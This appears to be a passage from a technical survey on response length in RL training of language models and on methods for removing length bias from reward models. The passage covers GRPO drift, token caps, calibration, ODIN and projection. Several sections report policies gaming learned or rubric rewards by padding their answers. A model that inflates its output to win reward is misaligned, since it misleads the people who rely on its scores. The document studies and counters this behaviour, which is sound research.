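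Schwab then followed a longer training process with branching choices and paths of different lengths. The expected reward started at 0.855. After 512 samples, it had risen by 0.021 without length weighting and fallen by 0.004 with it. By 8,192 samples, the length-weighted version had overtaken the other, at 0.971 against 0.955. The order was the same when Schwab halved or doubled the step size. An update that lowers the expected reward at first can still lead to a better policy within the same budget. Schwab designed the process to produce the initial reversal, so neither result can be used to estimate how often a language model would lose accuracy in this way.

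## Why length rises, falls and wanders during training

The formulas for the push on length describe one update, but a training run contains hundreds or thousands, and each changes the answers that determine the next push. With a right-or-wrong reward, a problem's push is proportional to σ(L₁ − L₀), where σ depends on how often the policy solves the problem and L₁ − L₀ is the gap in length between correct and incorrect answers. Training changes both factors. Length keeps rising or keeps falling only if the sum of the pushes from all the problems keeps the same sign, which the algorithm does not guarantee.

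### Rising accuracy without a trend in length

This example uses a training set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. On the easy ones, wrong answers are hasty guesses of 300 tokens and correct answers take 1,500. On the medium ones, correct answers take 1,000 tokens and wrong ones ramble for 4,000. On the hard ones, wrong answers stop at 2,000 tokens and correct answers need 4,000. The example keeps these six lengths fixed throughout training. For the idealised policy described earlier, without division by σ, a given amount of training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. In the table, those odds increase ninefold from one checkpoint to the next.

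| Checkpoint | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Average accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 2,129 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2,208 |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2,027 |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 1,928 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 96% | 2,112 |

Accuracy rises at every checkpoint. Length rises by 79 tokens, falls by 280, then rises again by about 180, ending 17 tokens below where it began.

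Each set of problems affects response length most while the policy solves about half of it. The easy problems have the most influence at first, and the mean length rises because their correct answers are longer than their incorrect ones. The medium problems then have the most influence and lower the mean. Once the policy almost always solves both sets, neither has much influence, and the hard problems raise the mean again. Each problem pushes length in the same direction throughout, but the mean changes direction because the problems' weights change as accuracy rises.

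This is an arithmetic argument, not empirical evidence. Real runs are less regular because the lengths of correct and incorrect answers also change, which can reverse whether even a single problem pushes length up or down.

### How the choice of problems sets the direction

Fatemi and colleagues tested part of this account by training on three sets of just four AIME 2024 problems each. Their starting model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts on these sets on average. Answers became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO, whereas PPO had lengthened answers to the olympiad problems that the model never solved. The formula also predicts the shortening, because models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, like this one, write much longer answers when they are wrong.

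Fatemi and colleagues expect length in a large run to fall eventually, because more problems become solvable at least some of the time. That follows only if correct answers are shorter than incorrect ones on the problems the policy learns last. In the table above, correct answers to those problems are longer, and length rises at the end.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (LUSPO), Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show the effect of data at a larger scale. They used GSPO, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. Its answers got shorter when it trained on ViRL39k, a collection of questions about science, charts and diagrams, but got longer when the researchers added DAPO-MATH-17k, a set of mathematics problems. They attribute the reversal to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require. The experiment supports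 an effect of the data, but this explanation is an inference, and confirming it would require the lengths of correct and incorrect answers on each dataset.

Response length depended on the loss as well as the data. When Liu, Yin and colleagues replaced GSPO with GRPO and changed nothing else, the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B grew longer instead of shorter. They attribute the difference to clipping, which, with the limits they used, removes more incorrect answers than correct ones under GSPO. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the bias toward short ones among them shortens the model's answers.

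Response length keeps rising or falling only if training keeps pushing it in the same direction. Some rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, seem to push it steadily upward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Across 500 prompts and eight checkpoints, longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that asked for something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to the criteria that asked for something to be absent. The paper does not establish causation, but a reward that adds points for each item covered encourages longer answers throughout training.

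### How the token cap reverses a push

The cap can change the sign of a problem's push by turning correct answers into failures. Suppose four answers would take 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens to finish, and only the 3,000-token answer is wrong. Without a cap, the correct answers average 4,333 tokens, and the group's net push is 4 × 0.433 × (4,333 − 3,000) ≈ +2,309. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the two longest answers are cut off before they finish and get no reward. The only correct answer left has 2,000 tokens, the three failures average 3,731, and the net push is about −2,998.

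A cap on response length has little effect while answers are short. As answers get longer, the cap cuts off more of them, so length may grow freely at first and then level off or fall. Han and colleagues note that answers over the limit almost always receive a negative advantage under GRPO, which suppresses growth. This follows from how the verifier scores those answers, and the researchers did not test it separately by varying the cap.

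The closest thing to an experiment on the length cap came when DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers doubled it from 32,768 tokens and the model's responses jumped in length. Part of such a jump is mechanical, because answers that the old cap would have cut off can now finish, even if the policy has learned nothing new. Accuracy rose at the same step, so some of those longer answers must have been correct.

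The cap restrains growth only if the grader fails unfinished answers. In the legal and financial runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, where language models did the grading, the cap did not restrain growth, perhaps because a grader that reads the text can give an unfinished answer credit for what it covers. Responses grew longer with every grader the researchers trained on, so the cause is probably something the runs shared, such as the form of the reward or the lack of an effective KL penalty. The share of truncated answers varied between graders, however, and the paper warns that the cap may interact differently with each.

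### When nothing pulls length back

Now suppose that length has no relation to correctness. The expected push is zero, but every update relies on a small sample. If a group contains four correct and four incorrect answers and lengths have a standard deviation of 600 tokens, the gap L₁ − L₀ has a standard deviation of

600 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 424 tokens

Chance alone will often produce a gap of several hundred tokens, and the update shifts length in the direction of that gap. Averaging over 16 such groups reduces the noise but still leaves a standard deviation of 106 tokens.

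When the reward does not depend on length, a chance increase in mean length is no more likely to be followed by a decrease than by another increase. Each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes add up like a random walk. If each step moves mean length by about s tokens in a random direction, the typical distance from the start after T steps is s√T tokens. A steady push of d tokens per step moves mean length by dT tokens. With s = 10 and d = 1, both give 100 tokens after 100 steps. In a shorter run, the random changes can hide the steady push, and mean length can climb for dozens of steps without any lasting cause.

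The chance gaps follow from the statistics of sampling, but the claim that they accumulate into visible drift is an inference. Researchers could test it by repeating a run with the same data and different random seeds. A strong KL penalty would counteract the drift, but many recent projects train without one.

Rewarding accuracy does not always correct drift in length either. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on eight problems until it solved all of them every time, the reward stopped favoring any length over another. In a mixed training set, the same happens with each problem the model masters, and the length of its answers to that problem then depends on updates from other problems.

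### Five runs that differed only in their data sample

The most informative repeated-run experiment comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model MiniCPM5-2B-Base with GRPO five times, for 200 steps each. Each run used a different random draw of 2,048 problems from DAPO-MATH-17k. They capped responses at 10,240 tokens, averaged the loss over all tokens, and used no KL penalty.

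On the same 297 test problems, the five finished models averaged between 652 and 2,264 tokens per answer. The models differed only in the draw of training problems, yet one wrote about 3.5 times as much as another. The researchers kept the training program's random seed fixed, which excluded other sources of noise, so the full variation between runs may be larger. The figures do not include answer lengths before training, so they do not show in which runs answers grew longer and in which they became shorter.

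These results fit the idea of accumulated chance, but they could also mean that longer answers were better and the reward was not flat. The two runs with the shortest answers, at 652 and 831 tokens, also had the lowest accuracies, at 24.7% and 26.8%. The other three scored between 29.8% and 34.7%. In that case, the short runs stayed short because a policy that happens to become brief early on rarely samples long answers and has few chances to learn that they succeed.

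Results from the study's second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, do not clearly support either explanation. Its three GRPO runs all scored about 23%, and the correlation between their lengths and accuracies was −0.52, which means little with only three runs. Under the same training recipe, the Qwen runs averaged 1,621 tokens, compared with 1,208 for MiniCPM. This 413-token difference between base models is well within the range produced by varying the data sample alone.

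Larger effects do stand out. The paper's own method gives more credit to tokens where the model's two most likely choices were close in probability. On the same five draws of problems, it produced models whose answers averaged 2,812 to 4,066 tokens, so its shortest result was longer than GRPO's longest. But if one algorithm's answers are only twice as long as another's after a single run of each, the difference could be due to chance. This applies to many published comparisons, including the pair of curves for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different datasets.

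### What length and accuracy did in published runs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard example of steady growth in response length. Its developers described the increase as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That is too strong, since they doubled the length cap during the run and GRPO's per-response averaging may have contributed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes their description, but in its own runs on programming tasks, the median length fell for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. The decline was similar when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

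Early shortening is also common. Fatemi and colleagues cite two open projects, TinyZero and DeepScaleR, as cases where answers became shorter at first without any loss of accuracy. They cite SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained a range of open base models, both among works where length and accuracy rose together and among works where longer answers did not necessarily perform better.

*Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which trained a model on questions about images, gives the clearest report of response length fluctuating without a trend. The mean reward rose from 0.4–0.5 in the first twenty steps to 0.65–0.75 in the second half of the run, while response length oscillated within a fairly stable range and ended near its initial value.

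In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, the collapse and the runaway growth in length both started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and differed only in the reward. When the researchers added a length penalty to the rubric reward, length stayed in a narrow range for all 400 steps.

The table compares runs with data on both the length trend and the accuracy before and after training. Phi-4-mini is a small Microsoft model that Han and colleagues trained on mathematics for 200 steps.

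| Model and training | Token cap | Change in length | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, GRPO | 32,768, then 65,536 | Grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens | 15.6% → 77.9% on AIME |
| Phi-4-mini, GRPO | 4,096 | Grew gradually | 40.2% → 49.8% on four mathematics tests |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 4,096 | Grew | 39.2% → 44.0% on six image tests |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GSPO | 4,096 | Shrank | 39.2% → 43.6% on the same tests |
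| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GSPO with added mathematics | 4,096 | Grew | 39.2% → 43.6% on the same tests |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, GRPO | 1,024 | Fell toward zero | 65.2% → 75.2% on MMAU |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, rubrics without a length penalty | 1,024 | Grew until unstable | 65.2% → 77.2% on MMAU |

Accuracy rose in every row. The two GSPO runs moved length in opposite directions and reached the same average accuracy. The audio model gained ten points on MMAU, a multiple-choice test, while its answers shrank to almost nothing. The paper treats this collapse as a problem, and its full method scored higher, at 78.0%. But most of the improvement over the untrained model came with little written reasoning, perhaps because many of the questions test audio perception.

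Length can matter. Liu, Yin and colleagues compared GSPO with LUSPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a text-only model. The model trained with GSPO averaged 2,611 tokens on validation problems and scored 37.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, while the one trained with LUSPO averaged 3,940 tokens and scored 41.3%. They regard faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability. Since the loss changed along with the length, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning and how much from a better update.

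### What a length curve can show

A length curve makes some failures easy to see. A mean length of one token shows that the policy has stopped answering, and a mean just below the cap shows that many answers are incomplete. The curve also shows how much compute goes into generating answers, which matters for the run's budget.

The length curve is much less useful for finding causes. A rising curve could come from a reward that favors long answers, per-response averaging, hard problems becoming solvable, or chance. A flat curve is also ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* argues that stable length is evidence against the possibility that its reward rose because the policy was listing more candidate answers. This is reasonable, because longer lists take up more space. But the mean can also stay stable when answers to medium problems get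 shorter and answers to hard ones get longer.

Response length may also stay the same on training prompts while changing a great deal on other prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models trained with verifiers and models trained with reward models. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, every trained model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466. On the everyday instructions of AlpacaEval, the base model averaged 668 tokens, while models trained with a verifier averaged 434 to 440, about a third less. Models trained with a reward model ranged from 400 tokens, when the training prompts were mathematics, to 729, when they were conversations.

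### What to log alongside the mean

The most useful addition is to record the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports a run of a 4-billion-parameter model in which the mean length of correct answers rose but stayed below about 4,000 tokens. The mean for incorrect answers rose more sharply and later fluctuated mostly between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens, near the cap. With a gap this large, a change in accuracy alone can shift the overall mean. If correct answers averaged 4,000 tokens and incorrect ones 10,500, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% would reduce the overall mean from 7,900 to 6,600, even though neither group's mean had changed.

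The same log shows that correct and incorrect answers both grew and that the incorrect ones were much longer, a difference the overall mean would have hidden. The reasons are uncertain. According to the paper, the reward penalized length only in correct answers, so nothing in it opposed the growth of incorrect ones. The method also adds guidance from a teacher model at every token, which could have affected length. The problems the model still failed may also have been harder, which could have contributed to the longer incorrect answers.

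To detect selection, developers also need to split length by difficulty. In the example with easy, medium and hard problems, correct answers average about 1,480 tokens at the first checkpoint and 2,110 at the last, even though the length of a correct answer to each problem stays the same. The average rises because more of the correct answers are to hard problems. Developers can avoid mistaking this shift for longer answers to the same problems by using a fixed set of test prompts, grouped by how often the model solved them before training.

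Grouping problems by how often the model solves them can introduce an error, because a problem that the model happened to solve unusually often in the sample used for sorting will look harder when measured again. To avoid this when comparing accuracies, *Margin-Guided Token Credit* sorts problems using 16 of the 32 answers to each and measures accuracy on the other 16. The same split works for comparing lengths.

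Truncated answers should be counted separately because their recorded length is only a minimum. In the legal and financial runs, where mean length ended at about 4,900 tokens with a cap of 5,000, nine in ten answers must have hit the cap if the rest averaged 4,000. At that point the length curve flattens even if the policy is still becoming less likely to stop. The share of truncated answers and the mean length of completed ones show such a change more clearly.

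The spread of lengths is also worth recording, because a narrow spread limits how much the reward can change length later. The covariance between reward and length equals their correlation times the two standard deviations, so halving the spread of lengths within a group halves the reward's effect on length if nothing else changes. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trained a model with and without a bonus for correct answers whose length differed from the average. Without the bonus, mean length fell to around 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation shrank to between 600 and 800. With it, the mean grew to between 1,500 and 2,500 and the standard deviation stayed between 1,200 and 1,400.

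Measurements of the text itself can help interpret a sudden change in length. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini with their method, Cliff, length spiked early, then gradually stabilized. They also tracked where the first mistake occurred in each incorrect answer. Within about 50 steps, it moved to roughly the halfway point, which suggests the model was getting further into problems before making a mistake. Harmless padding at the start of an answer would also move the first mistake later, so this measurement is most convincing together with the rise in accuracy they found.

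Developers can also estimate how the reward should be pushing length at each step by averaging σ(L₁ − L₀) over the prompts in the batch. This uses only rewards and lengths that the training program already has. If length rises for many steps while the average is negative, a right-or-wrong reward is unlikely to be the direct cause, and developers can next check the weights in the loss, the clipping and the KL penalty. If the average keeps changing sign and stays close to zero, the changes in length may be due only to which prompts and answers the run happened to sample.

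## Removing length from a learned reward

If a learned reward is making answers longer, a developer can change the preference data, the reward model, the trained reward model's scores or the settings of the reinforcement learning run. All of these fixes are difficult because longer answers are sometimes better and the preference labels don't show when. The policy will keep padding its answers if the correction is too weak, and will learn to leave things out if it is too strong.

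### Changing the preference data

The most direct fix is to change the training data so that length no longer predicts the labels. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in bins of ten tokens. If 500 pairs had a preferred answer about 20 tokens longer than the other and 400 had one about 20 tokens shorter, they would discard 100 of the 500 to equalize the counts. They also tried two other changes to the data, one of which kept only the roughly half of pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, because the easy pairs seemed to teach the bias.

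The other method, random pairing, added 25% more data. Each new pair matched a prompt's own losing answer with a winning answer to a different prompt, and the losing answer was labeled as better. To rank such a pair correctly, the reward model has to identify which answer addresses the prompt. Length doesn't help with this and may mislead slightly, since winning answers tend to be longer.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, followed by the average correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

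| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's correlation with length, but also nearly all of its other ability to predict preferences. Lost data probably explains little of this, because the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, so balancing requires discarding only a little over a tenth of them. On Stack, the balanced model still predicted 61.9% of labels without help from length, and PPO with that model gave the best result among these experiments. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the simulated judges preferred them to standard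 PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time.

On RLCD, the reward still correlated with length after balancing, possibly because the reward model learned features such as a helpful tone or added detail, which are independent of length in the balanced pairs but correlate with it in the policy's own answers. Random pairing also shows that a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee shorter output. On RLCD it reduced the correlation to 0.43, yet PPO then produced answers of 112 tokens, compared with 94 under the original reward. On WebGPT it did shorten answers, from 230 tokens to 139, with a 49% win rate against standard PPO. *RRM* (2024) extends this idea by using responses from other prompts to balance superficial features between preferred and rejected answers.

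Balancing can use only the answers already in a dataset. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create new answers that vary length while keeping content fixed, or vary content while keeping length fixed. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Automated edits produce, say, four versions of A at B's length and four versions of B at A's length, and a classifier checks that each version keeps its original meaning. The reward model then repeats the comparison with each version. If its preference flips in five of the eight comparisons, the flip ratio is 0.625. Any ratio above 0.5 marks the pair as length-biased, and the shortened A goes into the training data with B labeled as the better answer. A second kind of pair matches A with a version of the same length that has details removed or facts changed, with A labeled as the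 better answer.

Kim and colleagues report that the rewards show less length bias and the policy gives more concise answers. The method's weak point is that the new label for the shortened A comes from the biased reward model's comparisons at equal length, not from a person. If the edit removed a useful explanation and the classifier missed it, the label penalizes A for an omission that the original answer did not have.

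### Giving length a score of its own

Two methods leave the data alone and train a second scorer to absorb the effect of length, then discard it before reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, a quality score Q and a length score L, both computed from the same internal features. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum:

−log σ(Q(better) + L(better) − Q(worse) − L(worse))

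The sum has to predict the labels, but either score can do the work. If L already puts the better answer two points ahead, the predicted probability is σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the pressure on Q to widen the lead is only 0.12, compared with 0.5 if neither score had separated the answers. Pairs that length explains therefore teach Q little. To make sure that L takes on length and Q doesn't, a second loss term uses their correlations ρ with the number of tokens in each batch:

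|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when L follows length perfectly and Q has no correlation with it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no value model. They trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's score from a language model judge against its average length, and compared the best scores at each length. This is a fairer test than a single win rate, because a judge's bias toward long answers has less effect when the answers compared are equally long. Policies trained on Q alone scored higher at a given length than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the search over settings for the ordinary runs was larger and included length penalties and limits on the reward.

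Shen and colleagues had used a related idea, a product of experts. Their main expert is a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and their bias-only expert is a much smaller network with a higher learning rate. Random noise added to its input obscures the meaning of the text, which should leave it with cruder clues such as length. During training the two scores are multiplied:

combined score ∝ (main expert's score) × (bias-only expert's score)

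Multiplying the two experts' scores adds their logarithms, so the bias-only expert can fit the easy pairs and leave less for the main expert to fit, much as L does for Q in ODIN. PPO then uses only the main expert.

The correlation between score and length fell modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ and from 0.28 to 0.22 for one built on LLaMA. The effect on the policy was clearer, as PPO raised the average response length from 513 tokens to 689 with the ordinary reward but only to 586 with the main expert. In a limited number of human comparisons by Shen and colleagues, policies trained with the main expert earned 57% of the points against ordinary PPO, counting a tie as half a point.

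The product of experts isn't designed to isolate length specifically, so the bias-only expert can learn whatever a small network finds easy. In the BLOOMZ tests, it predicted about 67% of preferences, within a point of the main expert. Always choosing the longer answer would predict about 58% on similar data. The bias-only expert had evidently learned much besides length, and some of what the method discards may have been valid evidence of quality. ODIN targets length more precisely, but it forces the correlation between quality and length to zero even where better answers are longer.

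*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also adds a term to the reward model's loss to discourage dependence on length. In PPO runs, its reward models gave a better trade-off than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

A correlation detects only a straight-line trend. If a score rises steeply up to 100 tokens and then declines slowly, the two parts can cancel and give a correlation near zero, although length still affects the score everywhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore learn the curve first, with their small network that predicts an ordinary reward model's score from length alone. They then continue training the reward model with the loss

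−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the small network's prediction from length. The first term preserves the ability to predict preferences, and the second penalizes any resemblance to the fitted curve. The two networks take turns training, eight steps each, so that the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

They compared the result with other methods on the same Anthropic conversations they had used to measure the bias. Each cell gives accuracy on all pairs, then on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, then on pairs where it was shorter.

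| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1%, 80.7%, 56.9% | 66.4%, 80.9%, 47.6% |
| With length penalty | 70.5%, 79.8%, 59.0% | 67.3%, 79.4%, 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1%, 78.6%, 59.5% | 67.8%, 76.8%, 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8%, 73.6%, 65.7% | 67.3%, 69.1%, 66.4% |

Bias fitting reduced the gap between the two kinds of pairs from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. ODIN left gaps of about 20 points for both models. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the gains on one kind of pair offset the losses on the other.

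To test the effect on a policy, Zhao and colleagues relabeled 8,000 preference pairs with each reward model and trained on them with DPO. With bias fitting, the Qwen policy's answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 under the ordinary reward model. Its length-controlled win rate, which statistically adjusts a judge's verdicts for differences in length, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. They did not use PPO, citing the compute it requires and its sensitivity to settings.

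### Correcting the scores of a finished model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and a developer may be using one that someone else trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores afterwards. They collect a pool of scored answers and estimate the typical score at each length. In the simplest version this is

m(ℓ) = average score of answers whose length is within d of ℓ

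and the corrected score is r(y) − m(length of y). Suppose answers of around 100 tokens average a score of 1.0 and those of around 300 average 1.8. A 300-token answer with a score of 2.0 beats a 100-token answer with 1.5. After correction, the long answer has 0.2 and the short one 0.5, so the short one wins.

A second version replaces the local average with a local regression. Around each length, it fits a straight line, giving the most weight to answers closest to that length, then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. This works better than the local average at lengths where the pool has few answers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

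The method assumes that true quality has no average relation to length, so it treats the whole curve m as bias. If 0.5 of the 0.8-point difference in the example came from real quality, the correction should remove only 0.3, and the long answer should still score 0.2 higher. Huang, Qiu and colleagues offer a constant that reduces the correction in such cases, but a developer cannot determine its value from the scores alone.

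Across 33 reward models on the RewardBench test, local regression reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so a penalty that is negligible for one can be excessive for another. The best version of the calibration raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average.

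Huang, Qiu and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt for DPO training. With one such reward model, Llama-3-8B's answers grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters under the raw scores but shrank to 1,867 under the calibrated ones. Its length-controlled win rate was 41.8% with raw scores and 51.4% with calibrated ones. A simple length penalty reached 50.0%, achieving most of the improvement without the more elaborate calibration curve. Gemma2-9B's answers still grew with calibrated scores, from 1,521 to 1,798 characters, but they grew to 2,365 with raw scores.

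The curve is fitted to answers pooled across prompts, so it can remove the overall trend and still leave scores dependent on length among answers to a single prompt, as Fein and colleagues later found. In a long reinforcement learning run, the policy may also move to lengths where the pool had few examples, and the developer would then have to fit the curve again.

### Removing a direction inside the model

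Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its output. Just before the final score, the network represents the whole answer as a list of numbers, a vector h. They average these vectors over wordy correct solutions to mathematics problems and over concise correct solutions to the same problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that stands for wordiness. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

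h′ = h − (p · h)p

Suppose h has only two components, and the first represents wordiness. A wordy solution is (3, 4) and its concise version is (1, 4). If the final layer computes the score as 0.2 times the first component plus 0.5 times the second, the solutions score 2.6 and 2.2. The correction sets the first component to zero, so both become (0, 4) and score 2.0. If the first weight were −0.2, so that wordiness lowered the score, the solutions would score 1.4 and 1.8 before the correction and 2.0 after it. The same operation therefore removes a bias in either direction, which matters because recent reward models often penalize wordiness.

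The table shows how often each reward model ranked a correct solution above a wrong one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Wordy correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
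| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

For three of the four recent models, the correction recovered most of the accuracy lost to wordiness and barely affected concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its length bias, but its accuracy fell below chance because it had distinguished these solutions only by length.

The correction can also go too far on other material. When Fein and colleagues applied the same direction to the varied prompts of RewardBench2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, as intended, but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Removing the second model's penalty on wordiness had raised its scores for long answers, and its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The correlation is pooled across prompts, so its rise alone does not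 prove harm, but together with the lower accuracy it suggests overcorrection. A direction learned from padded arithmetic may not separate padding from useful detail in advice.

Removing one direction may also not be enough. After the removal, a simple classifier could no longer distinguish wordy from concise solutions in AllenAI-Llama-8B, but it still did fairly well in the small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which seems to represent length in several ways.

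### Changing the run and keeping the reward

Singhal and colleagues also tried four changes to PPO with the original reward models. The first, reward scaling, replaced the score R with (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are running averages of the batch mean and standard deviation. The second tripled the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. The third dropped answers more than 24 tokens longer than the starting average and replaced them with others from the batch. The fourth added (1 − length/N)σ to the reward, where N was the starting average length, so that answers longer than N lost reward.

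The table gives mean length and win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Tripled KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
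| Long answers dropped | 127 tokens, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 tokens, 44% |

The best result came from reward scaling on WebGPT, which produced answers little more than half as long as standard PPO's that judges rated about equally good. Elsewhere, shorter answers usually came with a lower win rate, and length always ended above its starting point. These failures are consistent with the strong correlation between score and length. Dropping the longest answers removes many of the highest-scoring ones, and a penalty that cancels the reward for length can leave PPO with little else to improve.

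Reward scaling can slow length drift because, when σ is above 1, it shrinks the reward relative to the KL penalty. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ changes neither which of two answers scores higher nor the reward's correlation with length. If σ is 3, maximizing R/3 − 0.04 · KL is the same as maximizing R − 0.12 · KL, which is the objective in the run with the tripled penalty. The similar lengths on WebGPT, 128 and 120 tokens, fit this explanation. If σ is below 1, scaling enlarges the reward and should speed up the drift. Shen and colleagues used scaling to make PPO more stable, and it did so in their runs.

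Clipping the reward, by contrast, changes the comparison between answers. It counts every score above a limit c as c, so an answer that has reached the limit gains nothing from further padding. Chen and colleagues found that a well-chosen limit improved results near the starting length, while a strict one kept the policy from learning. In their experiments, smaller PPO updates also helped, by about 2.5 points at a given length. Reusing more samples from older versions of the policy made answers longer, contrary to what they expected.

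A KL penalty limits response length. On a summarization task, Shen and colleagues got 51-token summaries with the penalty and 220-token summaries without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones. But the penalty also limits useful changes. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on RLCD, the share of the reward gain unrelated to length fell from 27% to 19%.

### Training directly on preference pairs

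DPO has no separate reward model to correct. It treats β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] as the reward of an answer, where π₀ is the starting policy and β is a constant, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these rewards. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so many small changes can add up to a larger value for a long answer. Zhao and colleagues describe several variants that address this. SimPO drops the starting policy and divides by length, SamPO normalizes the log-ratios per token, and a third variant adds a length term to DPO's objective. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* adds training examples with explicit length instructions, so that the model learns to separate a requested length from a preference for content. Dividing by length removes the advantage of a longer sum, but if annotators preferred long answers, the labels still favor them.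 The studies of bias fitting and calibration used a corrected reward model to choose the preferred answer in each pair, so the correction reached DPO through its training data.

### What the corrections cost

The accuracy figures below come from different test sets, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. "Best of n" means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

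| Method | Change in accuracy | How the researchers used the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | −7 to −9 points | PPO |
| Random pairing | 0 to +3 points | PPO |
| Product of experts | Under +1 point | PPO |
| ODIN | 0 and +1 point | PPO, ReMax; later DPO and best of 8 |
| Bias fitting | 0 and +1 point | DPO and best of 8 |
| Calibration | +3 points on average | DPO; later best of 64 |
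| Linear probe | −1 point on average | Best of 64 |

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of the harm done by removing length bias, because the test labels usually have the same bias as the training labels. A reward model that stops relying on length loses some easy correct predictions, so its accuracy can fall even as it gets better at evaluating content. But balancing WebGPT by length lost more than these easy predictions. Accuracy fell by 8.9 points, while always choosing the longer answer on that dataset beats chance by 5.7 points.

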